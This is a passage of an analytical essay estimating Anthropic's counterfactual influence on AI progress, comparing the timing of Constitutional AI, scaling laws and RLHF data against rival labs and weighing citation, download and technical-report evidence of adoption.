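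| Work | Written rules or principles | Model judges without human labels for the task | Reinforcement learning on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's red-teaming, February 2022 | No | No | Yes, on the questioner |
| OpenAI's self-critiquing models, June 2022 | No | No | No |
| Sparrow, September 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Constitutional AI*, December 2022 | Yes | Yes, for harm | Yes |

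By September 2022, the one remaining step was to give the rules to a large model and ask for its opinion. Some of the people behind the earlier work also contributed to Anthropic's. Perez worked on the red-teaming paper, Scheurer's paper and *Constitutional AI*. *Constitutional AI* also thanks Christiano for discussions and Maja Trebacz, who worked on Sparrow, for comments on a draft.

The remaining step would have failed a few years earlier, obvious as it looks now, because small models are poor judges. Lee and colleagues found that the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences about summaries 62.7% of the time, not far above chance, while the largest agreed 78% of the time. At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues asked models simple yes-or-no questions about answers, such as whether an answer contained an apology. Accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the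 largest. A participant in the 2023 debate about RLHF recalled expecting related methods, in which AI helps people supervise AI, to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3. That model was about a hundred times too small.

Anthropic is less likely to have had a long lead if AI feedback required large models, because every lab that had one could start using the method at about the same time. These labs also had a reason to use it, since they were all paying people for tens of thousands of labels.

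### Who arrived at the same time, and who followed

Five days after *Constitutional AI*, a group of mostly academic researchers published Self-Instruct. They gave 175 hand-written tasks to GPT-3, used it to generate tens of thousands more along with the answers, and fine-tuned it on the results. Five days is too short for either group to have taken its method from the other's paper, so the two were independent. But Self-Instruct used GPT-3 only to generate examples, not to judge which of two answers was better, and it did not use reinforcement learning.

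Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, came closer. A user described in words how a program should behave, and GPT-3's judgment of whether it had done so became the program's reward. In one experiment, the program had to accept or reject offers to split a sum of money. GPT-3 could apply a user's idea of a fair split after one example with an explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average.

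Kwon and colleagues present using a large language model as a stand-in for the reward as their own idea. Their preprint dates from February 2023, but the paper appeared at ICLR 2023, whose submission deadline was in September 2022. The work was probably well advanced before Anthropic published, so I would class it as independent. It shows that a university group could think of replacing the human judge with a prompted model. However, the programs they trained played simple games and negotiated over objects, and a general assistant is much harder to judge.

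OpenAI is the most important rival. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), the company gave GPT-4 a user's prompt, a model's answer and a written rubric. GPT-4, which needed no training on human labels for this task, then classified the answer as, for example, a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. OpenAI used the classification to raise or lower the model's reward during reinforcement learning.

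OpenAI used a second procedure against hallucinations, which are claims that a model makes up. GPT-4 answered a question, listed the hallucinations in its own answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked it again, up to five times. OpenAI then added the original and corrected answers, as a pair, to the data for its reward model. This procedure is very close to Constitutional AI because both use self-criticism, revision, AI comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning, though OpenAI's targets a different fault and has no list of principles.

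The GPT-4 report relates its rubric graders to Sparrow and to Perez's red-teaming work. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release since early August 2022, four months before Anthropic published, but the report does not give dates for the graders or the hallucination procedure. Both companies probably built on the same DeepMind papers in parallel. Anthropic could still have influenced OpenAI, since the three months between Anthropic's paper and GPT-4's release were enough time to read the paper and write new prompts.

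Google's paper plainly derives from Anthropic's work. Lee and colleagues set out to test Anthropic's idea, and used Anthropic's published human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They also compared AI feedback directly with human feedback, which Anthropic had not done. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to a supervised model's 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also named the work by Kwon and colleagues among their inspirations, so Google might have tried this without Anthropic, though perhaps later.

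### What descends from the 2022 paper

By 2026 developers had several ways of training models on written rules, only some of which came from Anthropic. The methods that most clearly descend from Anthropic's Constitutional AI replace human comparisons with a model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes Constitutional AI as an influential example of that approach.

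Rubric-based graders came from a different line of work. Mu and his colleagues at OpenAI extended the GPT-4 approach by splitting a policy into simple statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer is judgemental".

 A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where the weights w reflect how desirable each feature is. Tuning the grader's prompts took only 518 hand-labelled answers. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, the method reached 97.1, against 91.7 for human feedback. Mu and colleagues call Constitutional AI the most prominent method of its kind but Sparrow the most related to their own. They also object that a principle such as choosing the less harmful answer leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. This line therefore runs mainly from DeepMind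 to OpenAI, with Anthropic's paper as a point of contrast. According to a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the tools that developers built for AI feedback later let them use rubrics as rewards in tasks where no program can check the answer, so the two lines have partly merged.

Model specifications are public documents that set out how a company's models should behave. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024, mainly to guide researchers and the people who label data for RLHF. It said it was still working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. The Model Spec was therefore a successor to the instructions that companies had always given their labellers. Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI to publish its own document, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that it did.

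Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. It trains a model to reason about the relevant safety policy before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the method to the observation that strong reasoning models answer more safely when they are given the policy. Because including every policy makes prompts very long, developers train the model to recall the right one. Constitutional AI also uses written text to produce training data, and OpenAI compared the two methods, so deliberative alignment probably drew on it to some extent. But the reasoning before answering came from OpenAI's work on reasoning models. Other researchers then used usage rules from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to help write policies in eight categories for *STAR-1* (2025), a small safety dataset.

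The most direct descendant of the 2022 paper is Anthropic's own constitution for Claude, though it has changed a great deal. The researchers chose the paper's 16 principles informally, for an experiment. By September 2023, the constitution ran to about five pages and borrowed from the UN's declaration on human rights and Apple's terms of service (Amodei and Midha, 2023, *Improving AI*). In January 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's new constitution* that it was replacing its list of separate principles with a document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic's continued use of a constitution is not evidence that the 2022 paper sped up anyone else.

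### Three descriptions, three lead times

If the idea is to use any training signal that comes from a model, Anthropic has no lead. *Constitutional AI* itself points out that the reward in ordinary RLHF already comes from a model, and in October 2022 Jiaxin Huang and colleagues at Google improved a language model by training it on its own most consistent answers.

Defined more narrowly, the idea is reinforcement learning guided by a model's preferences, without human labels for the task. Anthropic published this for a language model in December 2022 and OpenAI did in March 2023, so Anthropic's lead was three months if OpenAI worked independently. The lead shrinks to about zero if the game-playing programs of Kwon and colleagues count. If OpenAI's version depended on Anthropic's, the estimate has to be a guess about how long rivals would have taken. If three laboratories each had an even chance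 of finding the idea within a year, the average wait for the first to find it would be about six months, with a one in eight chance of more than a year. A range of zero to twelve months seems reasonable, with three as the best single guess.

The narrowest description requires a model to apply an explicit written constitution in training. If OpenAI's rubrics qualify, Anthropic's lead is still three months. If the constitution has to be a single public document of general principles, the nearest candidates are the Model Spec, which came 17 months later, and deliberative alignment, which came 24 months later. Neither is an exact match. Both came after Anthropic had made the idea famous, so they might have come even later without its example.

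| Description of the idea | Nearest rival | Anthropic's lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Any training signal from a model | Several, before December 2022 | 0 |
| AI preferences used in reinforcement learning | OpenAI, March 2023 | 0–12 months, perhaps 3 |
| An explicit written constitution | OpenAI, between March 2023 and December 2024 | 3 months to more than 2 years |

The range widens as conditions are added. Each one disqualifies some rivals, so the date of the first rival to qualify can move later but never earlier. Each also adds room for disagreement about who qualifies. With enough conditions, such as 16 principles and four rounds of revision, no rival would ever qualify and the estimated lead would be infinite.

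A long lead on a narrow idea may be worth little, because rivals can use the broader idea in the meantime. Suppose AI feedback of any kind gives a developer 10 units of progress a month, and using a constitution instead of a rubric adds 1 more. A three-month lead on AI feedback is then worth 30 units, and a 24-month lead on the constitution is worth 24. Multiplying the 24 months by the value of AI feedback as a whole would give 240 units, which is ten times too high.

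## Scaling laws: who else was close

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known scaling laws. It came from OpenAI in January 2020, a year before Anthropic existed. Four of the ten people who wrote it (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) later helped to found Anthropic. The paper therefore counts toward Anthropic's effect only if we remove the founders' whole careers, and not only the company, when estimating what would have happened anyway.

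### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with anywhere from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They recorded each model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. When only one resource was holding a model back, its loss followed a power law in that resource:

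L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076 for N parameters

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095 for D tokens of data

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050 for computing power C, divided as well as possible between size and data

The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on details such as the vocabulary, while the exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by only 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), but the trend held while computing power grew a hundred-million-fold. The ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss. A developer who wanted a better model could therefore worry less about redesigning it and buy more chips.

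The paper also gave a rule for using a larger compute budget, C. Model size should grow as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, so most of the extra compute should go to model size, even though loss falls faster with data than with parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a larger model learns more from each token and needs fewer training steps to reach a given loss.

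OpenAI was still using scaling laws three years later. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, tuning a model of that size by trial and error was impractical, so the company fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss accurately.

### Two earlier versions

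The Chinese search company Baidu had published power laws more than two years before OpenAI. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years of GPU time to test translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Theorists had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues stressed the importance of more computing power but did not give a law relating loss to computing budget.

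In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined data and model size in one formula. Leaving out a correction for very small models, it is

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that no amount of either would remove. They tested it on nine datasets. Using models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted the errors of larger runs on an image dataset and a text dataset to within about 5%. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, though, about a thirty-seventh as many as OpenAI's.

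Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the MIT-led paper, which made similar predictions, appeared after they had completed their own work. If so, neither group took the formula from the other's paper, and this is a clear case of independent discovery.

### Amodei at Baidu

Baidu is a less independent rival than it looks, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, used to work there. He joined its AI laboratory in November 2014 to work on speech recognition, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said that he had tried adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and kept seeing the same patterns. At first he assumed they were specific to speech.

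Amodei and his Baidu colleagues published their speech system in 2016. In a 2017 paper, Hestness and colleagues cite that work as earlier evidence of a power law, because the system's error rate fell predictably as the team added data. One of Hestness's co-authors, Greg Diamos, had urged Baidu to hire Amodei after reading his code. Amodei had left Baidu by the time the 2017 paper came out, but an estimate that leaves out his whole career must also leave out some of the work behind that paper.

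Baidu would probably have found the pattern without Amodei. He calls his discovery something like beginner's luck, and says Baidu's plentiful data and chips made the pattern easy to see. Diamos and the others would still have had both. Hestness and colleagues also found what looked like a power law in the results of a 2001 language experiment, which was run long before Amodei worked on AI.

Rosenfeld and colleagues, the MIT-led group, describe the Baidu paper as the most relevant earlier work, so Amodei's speech research indirectly influenced their formula. But they also cite three other papers, from 2015, 2017 and 2018, that reported power laws in data. Without Amodei, somebody would very likely still have published the basic formula by about 2019.

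### The formula, the belief and the money

Companies did not build huge language models just because someone had published a formula. Baidu's paper came out two years before OpenAI's, and no one used it to justify building anything like GPT-3. Baidu was in no position to do so itself, because fights over control had driven away many of its AI researchers.

Amodei believed in scale before he had a formula for it. He told Patel that the belief formed gradually between 2014 and 2017, as he saw the same patterns in speech, robotics and the video game Dota. He also credits Ilya Sutskever, who told him shortly before OpenAI began that "the models, they just want to learn". Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and did not leave with Amodei's group, so OpenAI would have had at least one influential believer in scale without any of Anthropic's founders.

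Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he and his future co-founders believed in scale more strongly than most people at OpenAI, and were among the first anywhere to do so. He said much the same about 2019 and 2020 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. He has an interest in saying this, but it fits the reluctance at Google and in China that Ellen described. In Anthropic's *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders, one of them recalled that earlier disappointments had left AI researchers afraid of ambitious ideas. Another agreed, and thought the industry had stayed cautious until about 2022. If many laboratories shared that fear, counting them overstates the chance that one of them would have acted soon.

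The founders' influence is easiest to see in OpenAI's spending. OpenAI gave Amodei 50–60% of its computing power for GPT-3, a project that cost tens of millions of dollars. Big Technology describes the step from the first GPT to GPT-2 as tenfold and the step to GPT-3 as a hundredfold. GPT-3 came out about 16 months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. If OpenAI, without Amodei, had instead taken two tenfold steps of that length, a model of GPT-3's size would have arrived about 16 months later than it did. The delay would have been shorter if Sutskever had pushed for the larger step himself, and longer if OpenAI had spent the money on something other than language models.

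| What has to arrive | Who else had it | Delay without the founders' careers |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for error from model size and data | Rosenfeld and colleagues, September 2019 | About 0 |
| A firm belief, at OpenAI, that scale pays | Sutskever, by about 2015 | Probably short |
| A language model of GPT-3's size | No clearly independent rival | Perhaps 6 months to 2 years |

The last row is the least certain. Several companies trained models larger than GPT-3 within two years of its release, but they had already seen GPT-3 work. We can learn from their dates how quickly they could follow, but little about when they would have trained such a model without that example.

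### Why OpenAI made its models larger

In Anthropic's recorded conversation, one of the founders says that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that the GPT models were not yet smart enough for RLHF. Another adds that a safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI did the scaling research because its members thought forecasting AI progress would help people take safety seriously.

Some earlier evidence supports the first reason, so the founders did not make up this motive after ChatGPT. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the language model in his unpromising 2017 prototype was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Amodei also told a journalist in 2019 that his team wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it.

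But "the whole reason" is too strong. The wish to forecast AI was a second reason, and Amodei gave Patel a third. He said that Alec Radford's work on the first GPT had convinced him that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere", because it needed only a little more training to do many other tasks. Someone who had never heard of RLHF could have scaled up for that reason. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT later showed that RLHF didn't need a model as large as GPT-3, but nobody knew that in 2019.

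If the founders' account is even partly right, OpenAI may have built GPT-3 when it did partly because it wanted to do RLHF. The contributions of RLHF and scaling would then overlap, and an estimator could credit part of GPT-3's early arrival to RLHF rather than all of it to scaling.

The account also weakens premise 5, that safety research is a small part of the work behind AI progress. Researchers who were trying to make AI safe led GPT-3, one of the largest capability projects of its time. Whether safety research was a small part of progress in 2020 therefore depends on whether GPT-3 counts as safety research. An estimator who counts it as capabilities work because of what it did should not then argue that people with safety motives had little effect.

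### DeepMind's correction

In March 2022, DeepMind showed that OpenAI's rule for dividing training compute between model size and data was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and used three methods to find the best division. All three suggested that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute.

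| If the budget grows | OpenAI's rule, 2020 | DeepMind's rule, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Model 5.4 times as large, 1.9 times the data | Both 3.2 times as large |
| 100 times | Model 29 times as large, 3.5 times the data | Both 10 times as large |

DeepMind tested its rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as it had used for Gopher, its largest model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It answered 67.6% of a large set of exam questions correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher, and because it was a quarter of the size, it also needed less compute to run. DeepMind had changed a few other things, including the training algorithm, and this was its only comparison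 at full scale, but the gap was large.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake partly to the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so a model measured partway through a long run looked worse than it would have if its schedule had ended at that point. This helped make the rule favour larger models. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small. Later researchers found further causes, such as leaving some parameters out of the count.

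Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas contradicted one another at very large compute budgets, because their rule increased data too slowly to reach the loss they predicted. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days, only one and a half times Gopher's budget, though they warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. They considered whether models might by then have learned everything they could reliably learn from text.

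The correct rule would have been within reach without OpenAI's paper. For one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same basic form as the MIT-led group had in 2019:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

With a fixed budget, a larger model leaves money for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when shifting a little of the budget either way makes no difference, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since D is proportional to C/N, it follows that

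N grows as C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, this is C^0.5, the Chinchilla rule. A lab with enough chips to measure α and β on large models could have derived that rule in 2019 from a formula that none of Anthropic's founders wrote.

The rule has held up better than some of the statistics behind it. DeepMind reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455 for the method that used this formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found the reported intervals implausibly narrow. The other two methods do not depend on that fit, and they gave 0.50 and 0.49.

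### Whether the first rule slowed AI down

OpenAI's paper may have encouraged companies to spend more, but it also led them to build models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, developers released models with up to 530 billion parameters but still trained them on roughly 300 billion tokens or fewer. Hoffmann and colleagues blame this on OpenAI's rule and on imitation of GPT-3. They estimate that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens.

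In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that switching from the first rule to the second had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 3.7, at the computing budgets typical of notable models in 2023. They also cite an estimate that these budgets grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, budgets take about 11 months to grow 3.7-fold, so a company that followed the first rule could have been most of a year behind where it would have been using the second rule with the same computing budget.

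However, that compares OpenAI's rule with the right one, and in the counterfactual nobody had published either. Developers might then have done worse, or they might have kept to the proportions of GPT-2, which had about six tokens per parameter. That would have put them closer to the Chinchilla rule, by accident, than GPT-3, which had fewer than two. DeepMind might also have taken longer to find the right rule without a wrong one to correct.

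The harm to efficiency was also temporary. After March 2022, a company could correct the misallocation in its next model, while it kept the larger budgets, the chips and the experience of training on thousands of them. GPT-3 was a hundredfold step, and misallocation reduced efficiency by a factor of less than four. If the paper was responsible for even a modest part of that step, it probably sped AI up on balance. Anthropic itself says the results justified the next step "in part", which is consistent with OpenAI building GPT-3 anyway.

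### How much of the progress came from scaling laws

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain. They first tested popular improvements on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extending the curves to 2023 gave them a total gain of 3,360-fold.

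| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, trained by OpenAI's rule | 352 times | 72% |
| From OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. Google invented the transformer and DeepMind corrected the scaling law that Anthropic's founders had proposed, so the founders were responsible for neither of the two largest gains. Their law is in this table only because DeepMind's correction of it was one of those gains.

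The founders still contributed something. By the same estimates, switching to transformers improved efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and several times that at 2023 budgets. Much of the measured progress in algorithms therefore came from spending more on an algorithm that already existed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents a 2026 model of an extreme case, in which a better algorithm is useless until developers have enough computing power to exploit it. If Amodei persuaded OpenAI to spend more and others followed, he made Google's transformer more valuable as well as making models larger. This is another reason to give more weight to the decision to build GPT-3 than to the formula.

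These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which spending rule most developers followed, so the 3.7 figure is not evidence of what the correction caused. Epoch AI also found that published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some estimates concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it, so even estimates that agree may not be measuring the same thing.

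Better data may have mattered more than any of these changes. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven public datasets and seven model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. (The match with the Chinchilla figure is a coincidence. The study looked for the best balance of model size and data for each combination, so its figures exclude any gain from a better rule for choosing that balance.) The study cautions that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

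None of these calculations covers RLHF or AI feedback. Gundlach and colleagues name Constitutional AI as an example of a method that makes models more useful without making their initial training more efficient. We therefore can't infer anything about either technique from a small share for scaling laws.

### What Anthropic published later

Anthropic continued to study scaling after 2021, but mostly in narrower areas. Its first paper on assistants, by Askell and colleagues, compared how different ways of learning human preferences improve as models grow. In 2022 its researchers measured how much a model's performance drops when part of its training text is repeated many times. These results were useful, but neither was a new general rule for allocating training compute, and OpenAI and DeepMind had already published such rules.

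According to Big Technology, Anthropic's early plan was to publish what it learned except for the core technical details of its models. Amodei kept to this in 2023 when Patel asked him why he did not expect a shortage of training data. He said there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but that he should not go into details.

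## What citations and adoption can show

Publication dates show how close a rival was to a technique, but not what it took from Anthropic. The public evidence of what rivals took is citations, downloads and developers' technical reports on how they trained their models.

### Citation counts

In the first half of 2026, Semantic Scholar counted about 4,100 citations of Anthropic's RLHF paper, by Bai and colleagues. Another website lists 4,260 for the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues. These similar counts are weak evidence that the papers were equally influential, because they seem to come from different databases. The InstructGPT count is probably from OpenAlex. Huang preferred Semantic Scholar because it indexes preprints directly and so covers machine learning more completely. InstructGPT's Semantic Scholar count is therefore probably much higher. A fair comparison would use counts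 from one database on one day.

For AI feedback, the natural comparison is between *Constitutional AI* and Google's later RLAIF paper. Anthropic's paper has had longer to collect citations, so the estimator should compare citations per month rather than totals. Even this rate can undercount Anthropic's indirect influence. The RLAIF paper credits Anthropic with the method, but a researcher who learned about AI feedback from the RLAIF paper may cite only that paper, even though Google took the idea from Anthropic.

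Most citations are only mentions. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 100 of the most prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues. Of the 95 papers classified in its published list, 16 (17%) used Anthropic's preference data and 79 only cited the work. Half of the 16 used the data for safety work, and the other half used it to test a general training algorithm without a safety aim.

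This survey doesn't show how many researchers used Anthropic's method, because a group that copied the method and collected its own comparisons would count among the 79. The sample also over-represents famous papers, since Chehbouni and colleagues used Google Scholar's relevance ranking to choose which papers to read. We therefore can't multiply 4,100 by 17% and conclude that about 700 papers had used the data.

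### Downloads

Anthropic released the data along with its RLHF paper on 12 April 2022. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 109,200 downloads and more than 156 models trained or fine-tuned on the data. Chehbouni and colleagues, writing in the same month, report more than 200 models. Their count includes models whose creators named the dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. It gives a student's experiment the same weight as a company's main product, and it leaves out companies that keep their training data secret. Downloads are even harder to interpret, because one person can download the same files many times.

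The amount of data involved in each "use" also varies widely. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gave five simulated participants 120 comparisons each, or 600 in total. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) kept 70,781 for training after discarding long examples. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used about 170,000, a tenth of them for validation. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used only the harmlessness comparisons, about 42,000.

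Popularity also doesn't show that the data are good. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of two. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

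Researchers kept using the data anyway, partly because other researchers had. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* calls the dataset "a standard benchmark for alignment research", and even a flawed benchmark is useful when researchers share it, because they can compare their results. Another dataset could have filled that role. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared Anthropic's data with three other public datasets that researchers often used: UltraFeedback, LMSYS Arena Preferences and PKU-SafeRLHF. Continued use in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about what researchers would have lacked without the data in 2022.

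### What developers took

Technical reports are better evidence than totals because they sometimes explain what a developer did with the borrowed work. The most informative is *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's family of freely downloadable chat models. Meta used both data and ideas from Anthropic. To improve Llama 2, it had the model write several answers to a prompt, chose the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. Meta cites Anthropic for the selection step, but it also cites a 2019 paper by Deng and colleagues that had proposed the same step. Meta used this method alone for the first few versions of the chat model and added PPO later, which is further evidence that developers had a workable substitute for reinforcement learning.

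Meta also credits Anthropic with inspiring Ghost Attention, a way of training the model to keep following an instruction given at the start of a long conversation. It cites Anthropic for observing that helpfulness and safety can conflict, a problem Meta addressed by training a separate reward model for each. But it took the formula for training those reward models from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and its reinforcement learning procedure from OpenAI's work on summaries.

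Sometimes a developer may have taken little more than a phrase from Anthropic. *TuCo* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning affects models' answers, reproduces an instruction for Llama 2 that begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant". The wording is close to Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless", but we can't infer from it how Meta trained the model.

DPO, the simplified form of RLHF, was tested on Anthropic's comparison data. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, Rafailov's group reported that DPO did better on this data than other RLHF methods. OpenAI's public comparisons of summaries could have served the same purpose, though they would have been a weaker test of conversation.

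The training data of newer models is less well documented. According to *TuCo*, Llama 3 and Google's open-weight Gemma models used a mixture of public, private and synthetic data for instructions and preferences. That mixture could have included a lot of Anthropic's data or none. Zephyr-Gemma, a version of Gemma that other developers fine-tuned, used synthetic preferences mainly about helpfulness. The Mistral models in the study had only instruction training, so their developer used no preference data for them.

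| Developer or paper | What it took from Anthropic | What it could have used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 2023 | Data: about 166,000 comparisons | More comparisons from Meta's own annotators |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Method: choosing the best of several answers | The same step from Deng and colleagues, 2019 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Method: inspiration for Ghost Attention | Repeating the instruction in every message |
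| DPO, 2023 | Data, as a test | OpenAI's comparisons of summaries |
| Google's RLAIF paper, 2023 | Method, and data for two of three tasks | OpenAI's rubric graders as a model for the method; newly collected data |
| Alibaba's Qwen, 2023 | Data, for work related to safety | Comparisons from its own annotators |
| Llama 3 and Gemma, 2024 | Unknown | Private and synthetic data, which both also used |
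| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Perhaps only the terms "helpful" and "harmless" | Other names for the same goals |

In every row where Anthropic's contribution is known, a substitute is easy to name. This suggests that the contributions saved developers effort more often than they made something possible. The table doesn't show that the contributions were worthless, because some substitutes would have cost money or taken time.

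### Why the evidence misleads

A download shows that a developer thought a public dataset was worth the small effort of downloading it, but very little about what would have happened if the dataset hadn't existed. People use free things they could do without, so measuring Anthropic's effect by citations and downloads exaggerates it.

Credit also tends to go to the best-known paper. Huang's opening sentence credits RLHF to the InstructGPT paper alone, although Christiano, Amodei and colleagues had published the method five years earlier. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* attributes Anthropic's preference data to its "Constitutional AI research programme", but people made the comparisons in that data, and Anthropic released it eight months before the Constitutional AI paper. The same appendix credits the Stanford Human Preferences dataset to Cui and colleagues, while *Llama 2* credits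 Ethayarajh and colleagues. Meta made a subtler error by citing *Constitutional AI* for context distillation, which Askell and colleagues had described a year earlier. In this technique, which inspired Ghost Attention, a model learns to behave as if a long prompt were present when it isn't. A count of citations to *Constitutional AI* would therefore include some that should have gone to older work.

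Researchers stop citing ideas that everyone has absorbed, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Meta credits its loss function to InstructGPT, but the same loss was already in the 2017 RLHF paper and rests on Bradley and Terry's formula from 1952. Meta's citation doesn't show that Bradley and Terry had no influence. Something similar is happening to Anthropic's observation that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Half of the papers that Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed mention this trade-off. Bai and colleagues presented it as a limitation of their data, but many later papers treat it as a general fact about safety. If researchers come to regard it as common knowledge, Anthropic's influence on them could grow while its citations fall.

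Closed laboratories add a different bias, because they publish so little. The 79 papers that cite Anthropic's work without using its data include OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Google's on PaLM 2. Those citations show that people at both companies had heard of the work, but not whether it changed what they built, which matters most in an estimate for the whole industry. Academics credit the work they build on much more carefully, but they train much smaller models.

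Finally, researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Amanda Askell's name on the InstructGPT paper and Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind have already made it hard to tell influence from shared staff. A Stanford laboratory now lists *Constitutional AI* among its publications because someone who co-wrote it has since moved there. Hiring such a person also brings in knowledge that never appeared in the paper, such as which experiments failed. Conversations can spread the same knowledge, and neither hiring nor conversation leaves a citation that an outsider can count.

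### Research designs that come closer to causation

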